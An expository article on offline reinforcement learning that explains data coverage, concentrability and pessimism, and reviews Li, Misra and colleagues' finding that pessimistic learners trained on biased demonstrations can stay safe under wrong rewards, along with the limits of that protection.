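# Designing demonstration coverage so that only safe policies are learnable

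## How does training data limit which policies can be learned?

Many systems that act in the world, from delivery robots to software agents, learn from records of earlier behavior instead of by trial and error. These records are always incomplete. A haulage firm's driving logs, for example, contain thousands of ordinary lane changes and almost no deliberate crashes, so a model trained on them learns a lot about changing lanes and very little about crashing on purpose. Coverage is how well a dataset represents the situations and actions that a particular way of behaving would involve. Engineers mostly regard poor coverage as a defect, but a designer can also leave things out on purpose, hoping that a system trained on the remaining data will behave safely even if its stated objective is wrong or missing. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023)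 proposed this as a new way of training agents, with an imperfect objective and deliberately biased data.

### States, actions and demonstrations

A delivery robot at a junction can carry its parcel by the pavement, which takes twelve minutes, or by the road, which takes five but puts it among cars. Researchers model such problems as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states (where the robot is, whether it still has the parcel) and a set of actions (pavement or road). It also has a rule that gives the probability of each next state after each action, and a reward, which is a number that scores each step. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the robot got there.

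A policy is the rule the robot uses to pick an action in each state. Its value is the expected sum of discounted rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ (0 ≤ γ < 1) gives later rewards less weight. A demonstration is a recorded sequence of states and actions from which the robot can learn a policy, such as one trip controlled by a human operator. In offline reinforcement learning, the robot must find a high-reward policy from a fixed set of these recordings, without trying any actions itself.

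### Measuring coverage

Two distributions matter. The data distribution μ(s, a) is the share of logged steps in which the operator was in state s and took action a. The visitation distribution d(s, a) is the share of steps that a given policy would spend on the same pair if the robot followed it, with later steps discounted:

d(s, a) = (1 − γ) × the sum over t of γᵗ × Pr(state s and action a at time t)

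The support of the data is the set of pairs for which μ is above zero. To express how well the data cover a policy, theorists take the worst ratio between the two distributions and call it the concentrability coefficient:

C = max over (s, a) of d(s, a) / μ(s, a)

In *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, Jiang and Xie (2025) treat 0/0 as 0 and any positive number divided by 0 as infinity.

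Suppose the only decision is at the junction, where 99% of the logged trips took the pavement and 1% took the road. A policy that always takes the pavement has a coefficient of 1/0.99, or about 1.01. A policy that always takes the road has a coefficient of 1/0.01, or 100, and one that takes the road on a tenth of its trips has a coefficient of 0.1/0.01, or 10. If no operator ever took the road, the coefficient is infinite for every policy that ever takes it.

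So coverage depends on both the dataset and the policy, and a large dataset can still cover the wrong states and actions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) gives a small example of deciding when to replace an engine. The policy that produced the data spent 85.8% of its discounted time replacing engines at low mileage, which the best policy never does. It spent only 4.2% replacing them at high mileage, compared with 31.0% for the best policy. The coefficient for the best policy is about 7.3.

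### Three learners on the same logs

Suppose a log holds 1,000 trips, 990 by pavement and 10 by road, each with a reward of 0 or 1. Pavement trips average 0.6. The true average for the road is 0.4, because near misses lower the reward, but seven of the ten logged road trips happened to earn a reward of 1, so the road's logged average is 0.7. A result at least that good would occur by chance about one time in twenty. The policy a robot learns from this log depends heavily on the algorithm.

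Behavior cloning ignores the rewards and learns to predict what the operators did. It gives the pavement a probability of 99%, and a robot that always takes the most likely action would always choose the pavement. If no operator had taken the road, a well-fitted clone would give the road almost no probability at this junction. However, a clone also reproduces the operators' errors.

A learner that picks the action with the highest average reward takes the road, because the road averages 0.7 and the pavement 0.6. More data on the pavement would not help, because the error comes from the ten road trips. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, prove that this weakness is general by constructing problems in which the best action makes up more than 90% of the data and the highest-average rule still falls short by a fixed amount,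 however large the dataset. The rule fails because, with enough rarely tried alternatives, one of them is likely to look good by chance.

Things get worse when decisions come in sequence. A value learner estimates Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s. Q-learning, the standard method, moves each estimate toward the target

y = r + γ × max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

where s′ is the next state. The maximum runs over every action, including ones that nobody took in s′. If the estimate for such an action is too high, the maximum selects it, and the error passes backward into the estimates for earlier states, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, named this extrapolation error. For problems small enough to keep a table of values, they also worked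 out exactly what Q-learning does with a missing pair: the estimate simply keeps whatever number the programmer gave it at the start.

The starting value of an unlogged action's estimate, rather than the data, can determine whether the learner prefers that action. Suppose the robot's reward is minus the number of minutes a trip takes, and its table starts at zero. The estimate for the pavement settles at −12, but the road was never logged and stays at 0, so the robot takes the road. In Rawat's engine problem, the same starting value had the opposite effect. He withheld one necessary action from the log. Its true value was 4.31, but a value learner without any penalty left it at 0. The estimates for the logged actions were all positive, so the learner ranked the withheld action below the logged alternative, at 2.00.

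A neural network's value estimates are also unconstrained where data are missing, even though it has no table of starting values. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) measured the effect in tasks with continuous actions, such as how hard to drive a motor. Logged actions averaged about 0.6 to 0.8 of the maximum possible size, but the actions with the highest estimated value were almost always at the edge of the permitted range, far from anything in the log.

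Fujimoto and colleagues trained a standard deep value learner to control a simulated one-legged hopping robot, using three separate datasets: a million varied steps with heavy random noise, the live stream of another agent's experience, and a million steps from an expert. In all three cases, the learner did markedly worse than the agent that produced the data. The second case is the most informative because both agents ran the same algorithm on identical data, but only one of them was acting in the world. An acting agent that overrates an action tries it, gets a poor result and lowers its estimate, but an offline learner never gets that result. Even on expert data, the learner soon drifted into actions that the expert would not take.

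The remedy is pessimism, or giving low value to actions whose consequences are not in the data. In the one-decision case, Rashidinejad and colleagues subtract a penalty of order 1/√n from each action's average, where n is the number of times the action appears in the log. With two actions, 1,000 trips and their suggested confidence level, the penalty is about 0.065 for the pavement and 0.64 for the road. The pavement scores 0.6 − 0.065 = 0.535 and the road scores 0.7 − 0.64 = 0.06, so the robot keeps to the pavement. An action that never appears gets an average of 0 and a penalty of 1, so it ranks below every other action.

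In Rawat's simulations, a retailer with 30 units of perishable stock chooses among ten prices over 20 periods, and each algorithm learns from 500 logged episodes. Behavior cloning reached 96.8% of the best possible return. Conservative Q-learning, a pessimistic method that lowers the estimated values of poorly supported actions, reached 92.6%. The value learner without this penalty reached 24.7%. The logging policy was already good, which favors cloning, and Rawat left a common stabilizing device out of the unpenalized learner to isolate the failure. Even so, the gap is far too large to be explained by tuning.

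Leaving unsafe behavior out of the training data does not by itself prevent an algorithm from learning it. The algorithm may rank the omitted behavior worst, best or somewhere in between, and will reliably rank it worst only if it penalizes behavior the data doesn't cover.

### What a pessimistic learner can guarantee

Pessimism also changes how much data a learner needs, and the reasoning is short enough to give in full. Write R(a) for the true average reward of action a, and L(a) for its logged average minus the penalty. The penalty is large enough that, with high probability, L(a) lies below R(a) for every action. The learner picks the action â with the highest L. Then for any other action a,

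R(â) ≥ L(â) ≥ L(a)

and so the shortfall R(a) − R(â) is at most R(a) − L(a), which is no more than twice the penalty on a. Put the pavement in the place of a, and the robot's choice is at most about 0.13 worse than always taking the pavement. The penalty on the road appears nowhere in that bound. It makes no difference how badly the log covers the road.

In a full decision process the result has the same shape. If the data cover the best policy with coefficient C, the algorithm of Rashidinejad and colleagues falls short of that policy by at most about √(S·C / ((1 − γ)⁵·N)), where S is the number of states and N the number of logged steps. Solving for N gives the amount of data that suffices for a shortfall of at most ε:

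N ≈ S·C / ((1 − γ)⁵·ε²)

up to constants and logarithmic factors. The requirement grows in direct proportion to C, so a coefficient of 100 calls for a hundred times as much data as a coefficient of 1. Halving ε quadruples it. The fifth power makes long tasks very expensive, though the authors' own lower bound contains only a third power, and they expect that changing the algorithm, with a sharper penalty and less noisy estimates, would remove the extra factor.

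This condition, single-policy coverage, requires the data to cover only one good policy, which need not be the best one. Jiang and Xie extend the guarantee to problems with too many states to list. In these problems, the pessimistic learner does nearly as well as any covered policy, provided that the functions it uses to represent values are rich enough. Uehara and Sun (2021), in *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage*, prove a similar result for a learner that builds a model of the environment, if the true environment is among the models it considers.

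Without pessimism, the standard guarantees require all-policy coverage, in which C must be modest for every policy the learner might consider. A learner that picks the policy with the highest estimate goes wrong if even one bad policy has an inflated estimate, so every estimate has to be accurate. Jiang and Xie give an example in which no dataset can provide this coverage. Suppose the robot passes 20 junctions, turning left or right at each, and routes never meet again once they split. There are 2²⁰ routes, or 1,048,576, and however the operators divide their trips, at least one route gets no more than 1/1,048,576 of them. The largest coefficient is therefore at least 1,048,576. Yet if the operators drove one good route every time, the coefficient for that route would be 1. Some environments are regular enough to avoid this exponential growth, but a designer cannot count on it.

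These theorems are about reward, so they can work for or against safety, because "any covered policy" includes unsafe ones. Suppose the reward counts only speed, so that road trips truly average 0.9 and pavement trips 0.6. With ten road trips in the log, the penalty lowers the road's score to about 0.26 and the robot stays on the pavement. With 32 road trips out of 1,000, the road's score passes the pavement's and the robot switches. Even a coefficient of 100 is finite, so enough data will overcome it. Making dangerous behavior rare in a dataset delays its discovery, but these guarantees stop applying to it altogether only if it is absent from the data.

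### Three meanings of "not learnable"

The phrase "only safe policies are learnable" can mean several things, and they fail under different conditions.

An infinite coefficient makes a policy unlearnable in the weakest sense, which is that no algorithm can guarantee to find or match it. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, writes that consistent improvement is then impossible without further assumptions. Rawat's stronger claim, that no algorithm can then guarantee to do better than the policy that produced the data, is too strong as a general statement. If operators split their trips between a good pavement and a poor one, a pessimistic learner can settle on the good one and beat their average, even though the log lacks the road, which is faster still. More important for safety, a robot can still adopt a policy that has no guarantee, as the robot with the zero-initialized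 table did when it took the unlogged road. Steier's "further assumptions" also often hold in practice. Jiang and Xie show that if values depend on a limited set of features, the data need only cover those features, so a robot that has crossed many driveways and car parks may have learned a fair amount about roads.

A stronger sense is active avoidance, in which the algorithm assigns low value to whatever the data lack, so the robot steers away from the road even if the reward would favor going there. Li and colleagues call the long-run form of this tendency a survival instinct. It depends on both the algorithm and the data, so a developer who switches to an algorithm that doesn't penalize what the data lack loses it, even with the same dataset. Keeping later training close to a policy learned from demonstrations, known as a behavior prior, also discourages departures from demonstrated behavior,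 but it penalizes the departure itself without estimating its consequences.

The third sense is lack of knowledge. If the road runs through a gate with a keypad and the code appears nowhere in the data, the robot may rate the road highly, with no penalty against it, and still be unable to get through except by guessing. Developers aim for this kind of limit when they filter dangerous material out of a language model's initial training text. The limit does not depend on the reward or on a pessimistic algorithm, but it lasts only as long as the knowledge stays out of reach, and a robot that is allowed to try the keypad can find the code. Rawat recounts a 2021 result by Zanette showing that, in some problems, a learner that can experiment succeeds in a manageable number of attempts, while an offline learner needs an amount of data that grows exponentially with the length of the task, unless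 its dataset already covers every state it could reach.

### Wide coverage and narrow coverage

If a dataset lets a robot learn to do well by any reward, it also lets the robot learn to do well by a bad one. Broad coverage is therefore a problem for a designer worried about a wrong objective. Most advice on collecting data for offline learning still favors it, because data covering every behavior is the safest choice when the designer does not yet know the best policy or the reward. Steier describes methods that explore an environment before anyone has specified a reward. These methods need extra data, but the same dataset can later serve any objective.

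According to Li and colleagues, wider coverage improves the best policy an offline learner can find when the reward is correct, but it can also leave the learner more exposed to errors in the reward. Narrow coverage limits both the gain and the exposure.

One of Rawat's experiments shows that some restrictions on a learner depend on narrow data. Batch-constrained Q-learning, introduced by Fujimoto and colleagues, lets the learner choose only actions resembling those in the log. In the pricing problem, a version of it reached 92.0% of the best return. Rawat then had the logging policy pick prices at random 90% of the time, which made nearly every price common enough to be allowed. The restriction now excluded almost nothing, and the result fell to 25.6%, about as bad as having no restriction. Conservative Q-learning, which adjusts values instead of excluding actions, stayed near 92%. High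 return is not the same as safety, but a rule that keeps the learner close to the data can likewise exclude an unsafe action only if the data leave it out.

Narrow data can also exclude safe behavior. If operators always keep to the pavement, even where a parked van blocks it and using a few meters of empty road would be the careful choice, the log omits that choice along with the reckless ones. Li and colleagues warn that a dataset's bias can conflict with what its user wants, and that offline learning may then go wrong even with the correct reward.

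## Can data make an agent safe when its reward is wrong?

Li and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged robot, the hopper, on recordings that lasted 457 steps on average, most of them ending in a fall. They reversed the sign of every reward, so that staying upright and moving forward were penalized. The trained hopper still stayed up for an average of 998 steps out of 1,000. An agent learning by trial and error from the same reward would score better by falling over at once than by standing, because a fall ends the episode and so stops the penalties. The offline learner behaved differently because of its pessimism and what the recordings left out. Li and colleagues prove that this combination can protect an agent from a wrong reward, and their experiments show where the protection fails.

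### A grid with a key and some lava

The smallest example is a five-by-five grid. The agent starts in a corner and has 20 steps. At each step it can move forward, turn left or turn right. The reward is 1 for reaching a key, −1 for touching lava, and −0.01 for every other action. After reaching the key, the agent stays there. The dataset has 500 episodes, made up of 100 identical copies of the best route to the key and 400 of a single route into the lava. Recording stops when the agent touches lava, while the key episodes run for all 20 steps.

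Behavior cloning copies the more common route, walks into the lava and scores −1.19. Pessimistic value iteration (PEVI) scores 0.92, the best possible result. It still scores 0.92 when Li and colleagues replace the rewards with zeros, random numbers or the negatives of the original rewards.

PEVI works backward from the last step. The value of a logged action is its logged reward plus the value of the next state, minus a penalty of β/√n, where n is again the action's count in the log and β sets the size of the penalty. If a state has no logged actions at that step, PEVI gives it a floor value, lower than any return the agent could get. The lava square is such a state, because every recording that reaches it stops there.

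Suppose the reward is negated, so that the agent gets 1 for touching the lava and −1 for taking the key. If β = 1 and the agent touches the lava on step 5, with 15 steps left, the paper's formula gives a floor of −17, so the lava route is worth about 1 − 17 = −16. The key route loses 1 for the key and at most 0.1 in penalties on each of the 20 steps, so it is worth about −3. The agent therefore takes the key, even though its reward favors the lava.

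The grid is an easy case because the data contain only two routes, and only the good one runs to full length. An agent that has to stay within the data will therefore take the good route whatever its reward is.

### Pessimism as a hidden constraint

To generalize the example, Li and colleagues define a cost that is 1 for any state and action outside the support of the data and 0 inside it. They then show that a sufficiently pessimistic learner approximately solves this problem:

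maximize the expected discounted reward, subject to an expected discounted cost of zero

The constraint follows from how a pessimistic learner treats rewards it cannot check, without being written into the algorithm. Many reward functions agree with the data everywhere inside its support and differ outside it, so the data can't be used to distinguish them. Li and colleagues call an algorithm sufficiently pessimistic if its policy does nearly as well as any well-covered policy under all of these reward functions, including ones that are very low outside the support.

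The main step of the argument is short. Let π̂ be the learned policy and π† the best policy, by the logged reward, that never leaves the support. Write V for a policy's value under the logged reward and C for its expected discounted cost, which measures the time it spends outside. Now consider a reward that matches the log inside the support and is lower by P outside it. Under this reward π† loses nothing, because it never leaves, while π̂ loses P × C(π̂). A sufficiently pessimistic learner still has to come within some small error e of π†, so

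V(π̂) − P × C(π̂) ≥ V(π†) − e

and therefore

C(π̂) ≤ (V(π̂) − V(π†) + e) / P

The difference V(π̂) − V(π†) is what the learned policy gains by leaving the data. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, this gain is at most 200. A penalty of 10,000 then keeps the discounted time outside the data's support below 0.02 plus the contribution of e.

Raising the penalty P does not remove that contribution. MOReL, an algorithm that learns a model of the environment, treats poorly known regions as a trap. Its bound on e grows in proportion to P and shrinks only with the fourth root of the number of logged steps. Dividing the bound by P therefore leaves an error that a larger penalty cannot reduce, and halving that error takes sixteen times as much data.

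Li and colleagues show that nine published algorithms can meet the condition, though they only outline the proof for one. The proofs cover problems with a finite list of states and actions, and they don't address the difficulty of finding a good policy with a neural network. Behavior cloning doesn't meet the condition because, although it picks actions that are in the data, a series of such actions can lead to a place where the recordings stop, as it did in the grid.

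### When staying inside the data is good enough

Keeping an agent within the data helps only if the data contain little bad behavior. Li and colleagues say that a dataset has a positive data bias when policies that stay within its support also do well by the true reward. Formally, they consider every policy that nearly solves the constrained problem above for some reward in a class of possibly wrong rewards. The data are "1/ε-positively biased" if the true value of every such policy is within ε of the best possible. The bias therefore depends on both the data and the reward errors the designer wants protection from.

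The main theorem assumes that the data cover the best policy with a finite concentrability coefficient. If the learner is pessimistic enough and the data are positively biased, then for every reward in the class the learned policy comes within about ε + ι of the best true value, up to a constant factor on ι. It also satisfies

(1 − γ) × the sum over t of γᵗ × Pr(the agent has left the support by step t) ≤ ι

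where ι shrinks toward zero as the pessimism and the dataset grow.

The performance guarantee relies on the positive data bias, but the inequality about leaving the data's support requires only pessimism. This inequality gives the most important result for safety. If the data contain only safe states and some safe policy can stay among them, then with high probability the learner visits only safe states, whatever reward it receives. Li and colleagues tested this on filtered data from the SafetyGymnasium benchmark, with mixed results.

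The policy that produced the data does not have to be safe. On the project page *Survival Instinct in Offline RL*, Li, Misra and colleagues point out that the hopper they recorded does fall, but each recording stops when it is about to. A supervisor who halts a robot just before every accident produces the same kind of data.

Stopping recordings early also creates one of the two main sources of positive bias. Li and colleagues call it length bias, meaning that longer recordings are closer to the best behavior. It arises whenever someone cuts off attempts that are going badly, whether for safety or to save time. For episodes of H steps, Li and colleagues prove that the data are positively biased if every full-length recording earns close to the best return, however bad the shorter ones are. In the grid, the bias was perfect even though four fifths of the data were disastrous.

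The other source is expert bias. If the best policy produced all the data, the learner can stay within the support only by following that policy, so any reward leads to the same behavior. If the data came from a slightly worse expert who always acted the same way in the same state, the learner falls short of the best policy by roughly as much as the expert did. But if the expert acted partly at random, even a rare mistake is inside the support, and with enough data a wrong reward can lead a pessimistic learner to repeat it every time.

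### Sixteen thousand agents

The experiments involved about 16,000 training runs, including those used for tuning. Half of the 30 main datasets come from D4RL, a standard benchmark for offline learning, and record three simulated robots: a hopper, a two-legged walker (walker2d) and a running robot called halfcheetah. Each robot has separate datasets from a random policy, a half-trained "medium" policy and an expert. A "medium-expert" dataset mixes the last two, and a "medium-replay" dataset holds the varied experience of an agent during training. The other 15 datasets record a robot arm in the Meta-World benchmark.

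Li and colleagues compared five algorithms, giving each learner the true reward or one of three wrong ones: zero everywhere, a random number between 0 and 1 for each step, or the true reward with its sign reversed. ATAC (adversarially trained actor-critic) improves its policy against the least favorable value estimates that the data allow. PSPI works similarly, and the paper's proofs cover both. Implicit Q-learning (IQL) and conservative Q-learning (CQL) are popular in practice, but the proofs don't cover them. The decision transformer predicts the next action from past ones and a target return, without explicitly maximizing anything. Each reported result is an average over ten training runs, each tested on 50 episodes.

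The table gives ATAC's results on five of the datasets. Each cell shows the average number of steps before the robot fell or time ran out, then the D4RL score, on which a random policy gets about 0 and an expert about 100.

| Dataset | In the data | True reward | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hopper-random | 22; 1.2 | 79; 5.6 | 714; 22.6 | 553; 18.4 | 959; 30.5 |
| hopper-medium | 457; 44.3 | 808; 84.8 | 1,000; 94.0 | 999; 92.3 | 998; 91.5 |
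| hopper-medium-replay | 197; 15.0 | 1,000; 101.5 | 905; 65.7 | 909; 77.2 | 910; 48.1 |
| walker2d-medium | 840; 62.0 | 977; 86.8 | 1,000; 76.6 | 998; 76.8 | 1,000; 72.7 |
| halfcheetah-medium-expert | 1,000; 64.4 | 1,000; 91.5 | 1,000; 46.4 | 1,000; 44.9 | 1,000; 41.0 |

On hopper-medium, the robot stayed up longer and earned a higher true score with each of the three wrong rewards than with the true one. Imitation doesn't explain this, because a behavior clone lasted only 541 steps and scored 53.3. This dataset has the clearest length bias of all, with scores almost proportional to the length of the recording. The set-up might have contributed, because for the wrong rewards Li and colleagues deleted the final transition of each fall, so the data didn't include a fallen hopper. When they made the same deletion but kept the true reward, ATAC lasted 840 steps, still well short of 998. The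 true reward is higher for moving faster as well as for staying up, which may make falls more likely.

A hopper can stay upright while doing little of its task, as the hopper-random results show. The recordings last 22 steps on average, yet an agent trained on them with a negated reward stayed upright for 959 steps, with a score of only 30.5. The true reward gives 1 per step for being upright and more for moving forward. A hopper that stands still for 1,000 steps scores about 31, so the agent had apparently learned to stand still.

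Results were similar on the diverse hopper-medium-replay data. PSPI scored 101.4 with the true reward and 31.0 with the negated one, but the robot stayed up for all 1,000 steps in both cases. These recordings come from many versions of the agent and contain several ways of staying up, some of them useless, and the reward determines which one the agent learns. Wider coverage therefore leaves a learner more exposed to errors in the reward. For ATAC and PSPI, wrong rewards on the hopper data mostly reduced usefulness. The robot seldom fell, as one would expect from a theorem whose safety guarantee doesn't depend on the bias of the data.

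The halfcheetah cannot fall, and all its episodes last 1,000 steps, so there is no length bias. On the medium-expert set, ATAC scored below the average of its training data with every wrong reward. The reward could steer it toward the worse half of the recordings, and the further the reward was from the true one, the lower the score. On the expert set, ATAC scored between 92 and 94 with every reward, as expected from expert bias.

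The choice of algorithm also matters. On walker2d-medium, CQL kept the walker up for 991 steps with the true reward but only 105 with zero reward, and its score fell from 81.4 to 2.0. CQL is pessimistic by design, so pessimism alone guarantees very little. But the wrong reward is probably not the main cause of the drop, because CQL lasted just 130 steps with the true reward when the falls were deleted from the data. Li and colleagues suspect that its value estimates become unstable when no transition marks the end of an episode. This is a problem for designers, since deleting the falls should have made the data safer but instead made a widely used algorithm fail. The decision transformer, by contrast, lasted between 630 and 641 steps on hopper-medium with all four rewards, close to what we would expect if it mostly imitated the better recordings.

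In the Meta-World tasks, a robot arm has to press a button, insert a peg or open a drawer. Each dataset holds 10 recordings of a scripted controller and 100 of the same controller with heavy random noise. With the negated reward, ATAC inserted the peg in 92% of trials with new goal positions, compared with 82% with the true reward and 58% for a behavior clone. But it opened the drawer in only 35% of trials with zero reward and 72% with the true reward, while the clone opened it in 88%. CQL opened a door in 82% of trials with the true reward and never with the negated one.

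Li and colleagues partly created the bias in these data themselves. In the original benchmark, every recording lasts 500 steps whether or not the arm succeeds, and they note that such data generally have no positive bias. They ended each episode on success and marked the goal as a place where the agent remains forever, which in effect made the successful recordings the longest. This small change in how episodes end was enough to make the data favor the intended behavior.

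### How a distant penalty loses its force

Discounting limits how well a penalty for leaving the data can work. For the D4RL tasks, Li and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99 and let no value estimate in ATAC or PSPI fall below −200, or lower still if the data contained rewards worse than −1. Suppose the learner assigns −200 to leaving the support, and the reward is −1 on every step. Staying inside forever is worth

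−1 / (1 − 0.99) = −100

Leaving after k steps is worth

−100 × (1 − 0.99ᵏ) − 200 × 0.99ᵏ = −100 − 100 × 0.99ᵏ

which is below −100 for every k. The agent stays, although it pays for every step. Because the floor is always at least twice as bad as receiving the worst logged reward forever, no stream of punishments for staying can make leaving the better choice. This accounts for the hopper that stayed up under a negated reward.

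A reward that pays for a dangerous route is harder to resist. Suppose staying inside pays 0, while another route pays 1 per step for 500 steps and then leaves the support. Its value is

100 × (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰) − 200 × 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3 − 1.3 = 98

so the agent takes it. After 500 steps of discounting, the penalty of 200 counts for only 1.3. To deter the agent, the penalty would have to be about 15,000, and for a route that lasts 1,000 steps it would have to exceed 2 million. With the penalty at 200, any such route is attractive if it lasts at least 110 steps before it leaves the data.

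The remedy is to match the discount factor to the length of the task, as the robot-arm experiments show. A failed recording in those experiments lasts 500 steps, and the negated reward gives up to 1 per step. Li and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.998 for these tasks, which puts the floor at −1,000. The same 500-step route is then worth about −51, so reaching the goal is the better option for the agent. With a discount factor of 0.99, failure would have been the better option.

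The theorem's safety guarantee has the same weakness because it also discounts later steps. If an agent is certain to leave the support at step 500, the left-hand side of the inequality is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.0066. A guarantee with ι = 0.01 therefore permits an agent that always leaves the support, as long as it leaves late enough.

For episodes of fixed length, Li and colleagues give a version without discounting, which bounds the probability of ever leaving the support. This is a much better guarantee, but it requires a large penalty. Over 1,000 steps with rewards between −1 and 1, an agent could gain up to 2,000 by leaving, so by the inequality derived earlier, keeping the chance of leaving below 1% takes a penalty of about 200,000. Li and colleagues derive a far smaller penalty, 2H + 1 (2,001 here), as enough to make leaving unprofitable. But their proof assumes that any policy that can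 leave the support spends at least one step outside it on average. A policy with a 1% chance of taking a single step outside would lose only about 20 on average under that penalty, and a modest gain elsewhere would outweigh the loss.

### Choosing the degree of pessimism

The designer chooses how pessimistic the learner should be, and in these experiments that choice relied on the true reward. For each dataset and each reward, Li and colleagues tried up to four settings, ran the resulting agents in the simulator, and kept the setting with the best true score. They then trained ten new agents with that setting and reported their results. A designer whose reward is wrong or missing could not choose the setting this way.

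ATAC has a parameter that weighs consistency with the logged rewards against pessimism, and lower values make it more pessimistic. On hopper-medium, the best value was 100 for the zero and random rewards, 10 for the true reward and 1 for the negated reward. Across the ten hopper and walker datasets, the value chosen for the negated reward was lower than the value for the zero reward in eight and equal in the other two. A more misleading reward seems to require more pessimism, which is a problem for anyone who doesn't know how misleading their reward is.

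Tuning cannot explain the whole effect. Picking one of four settings conveys at most two bits of information, far too little to teach a robot to hop, and the agents trained on the true reward had the same advantage. It is unclear how badly an untuned agent would do, but one result gives a hint. When PSPI learned from hopper-medium-expert with random rewards, the two agents used for tuning stayed up for 925 steps on average, while the ten new ones averaged only 546. Li and colleagues think two tuning runs may have been too few.

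This dependence on trial runs is common in the field. According to *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Kurenkov and Kolesnikov studied the practice of tuning offline algorithms with unreported online tests and found that an algorithm's performance changes with the number of tests allowed. Li and colleagues did report their online tests. A designer without a true reward could instead choose the setting that keeps the agent within the data longest, which can be measured without any reward. Measuring it still requires running agents of unknown quality, so the first trials would have to be in a simulator or under close supervision.

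### Later work

Before Li and colleagues, Shin, Dragan and Brown found that some offline algorithms learn well from zero or random rewards on D4RL, and suggested that these algorithms behave like imitation learning when the data comes from experts. Li and colleagues added a proof and explained why wrong rewards can also work with data from poor policies.

Researchers who train reward models from human preferences have since treated the effect as a flaw in their benchmarks, because if an agent does well with any reward, its success is no evidence that the learned reward is right. Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, make this objection to D4RL, which most earlier papers in their area had used. They built new datasets from Meta-World and another set of simulated control tasks, on which good results depend on a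 good reward. Existing methods failed on many of these tasks even with a large number of preference labels. Li and colleagues had also used Meta-World, but wrong rewards often worked in their experiments. These different results on the same benchmark support Li and colleagues' claim that the protection comes from how the data were collected, and show how easily a different collection method removes it.

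Training with zero reward now serves as a reference point in this line of work. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), a paper on learning rewards from preference labels, compares each agent with one trained on the true reward and one trained on zeros. On most of its tasks, these two reference agents mark the upper and lower limits of performance, so the reward mattered there. The paper also notes that on purely expert data, offline algorithms depend little on the reward and act much like behavior cloning, which agrees with the account of expert bias.

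An agent could also receive worse rewards than zero, random or negated ones. *Universal Black-Box Reward Poisoning Attack against Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gumaste and Singh, 2024) shows that rewards built to mislead can do considerable harm to pessimistic learners when the data cover both good and bad policies. Pessimism keeps the agent to the covered policies, but the agent still uses the misleading reward to choose among them.

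Li and colleagues extend their warning about biased data to social biases, such as racial or gender bias. An offline learner can absorb these biases, and relabeling the data with a better reward may not remove them, in which case the designer would have to change the data itself.

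## Is it enough to remove unsafe states from the data?

A pessimistic learner tends to stay within its data, so the obvious way to make it safe is to delete everything dangerous from the data before training. Li and colleagues tried this on SafetyGymnasium, a collection of simulated tasks in which a robot earns rewards for doing a job and is supposed to follow safety rules, such as keeping away from hazards. Their 16 datasets cover two robots (a simple point robot and a car), four jobs (pressing buttons, driving in circles, reaching goals and pushing a box) and two levels of difficulty. They deleted every transition in which the robot broke a safety rule and trained ATAC and PSPI on the rest, without giving either algorithm any information about safety.

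For comparison, they took the best published result on each task from algorithms built for safe offline learning. Those algorithms learned from the full data, including the violations, and had a cost limit to aim for. Each cell in the table shows the number of datasets on which a learner stayed within the limit, then its average cost as a multiple of the limit.

| Job | ATAC | PSPI | Best specialized algorithm |
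|---|---|---|---|
| Buttons (4 datasets) | 2; 1.0 | 0; 1.1 | 0; 1.5 |
| Circles (4) | 0; 4.7 | 0; 4.3 | 1; 1.5 |
| Goals (4) | 3; 1.3 | 2; 1.3 | 3; 1.0 |
| Pushing (4) | 4; 0.8 | 4; 0.8 | 3; 0.8 |
| All 16 | 9; 2.0 | 6; 1.9 | 7; 1.2 |

Deleting the violations worked about as well as learning from them, except in the circle tasks. Li and colleagues suspect that the circle datasets are hard to learn from, because the specialized algorithms struggled there too. That can only be part of the explanation, since those algorithms incurred about a third of the cost.

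The limit was also generous. The benchmark averages its results over three limits on the total cost of an episode: 20, 40 and 80. ATAC and PSPI don't take a limit as an input, so Li and colleagues judged them against 34.29, the harmonic mean of the three. The lowest of their 32 results was a total cost of about 17.5, or 0.51 of that limit. None of these agents came close to visiting only safe states, as the theorem guarantees. Some were also of little use. On the two button tasks for the car, ATAC and PSPI exceeded the limit while earning rewards slightly below zero, compared with 0.21 and 0.13 for the specialized algorithms.

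The theorem also requires that some safe policy can stay within the support of the data. Filtering can break this assumption, which Li and colleagues call mild. Suppose a delivery robot crosses a road against a red light on every logged trip. A filter that deletes those steps leaves data from the pavement on either side but none of crossing the road. If the log also has no examples of a robot waiting at the curb, every policy has to leave the data when it reaches the curb, and the theorem's guarantee no longer applies.

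### Staying in the data by falling

Recordings of accidents cause problems even if the learner is never rewarded for an accident. When a recording ends in a fall, the dataset normally marks the last step as terminal. A value learner then treats the fall as a permanent state with zero reward. This makes the fallen state part of the data, and Li and colleagues point out that "the agent can stay within support by falling".

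Suppose a hopper receives −1 for every step it stays upright, with a discount factor of 0.99. Staying up forever is worth −100, while falling on the next step is worth −1. Pessimism adds no penalty to the fall, because the log records exactly what happens when the hopper falls, so it learns to fall over.

This is why Li and colleagues deleted the falls before training on wrong rewards. Removing only the terminal mark would not have been enough, because D4RL stores a placeholder instead of the real state after a fall, and a learner would have treated that placeholder as a state the robot could reach. A terminal mark is useful when it records a good outcome, as it did at the goal in the robot-arm tasks.

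### A car that cannot stop in time

A state can also be safe at present and still make an accident certain. Consider a car traveling at 10 m/s toward a wall 5 m away, with brakes that can slow it by 8 m/s every second. Its stopping distance is

v² / (2 × 8) = 100 / 16 = 6.25 m

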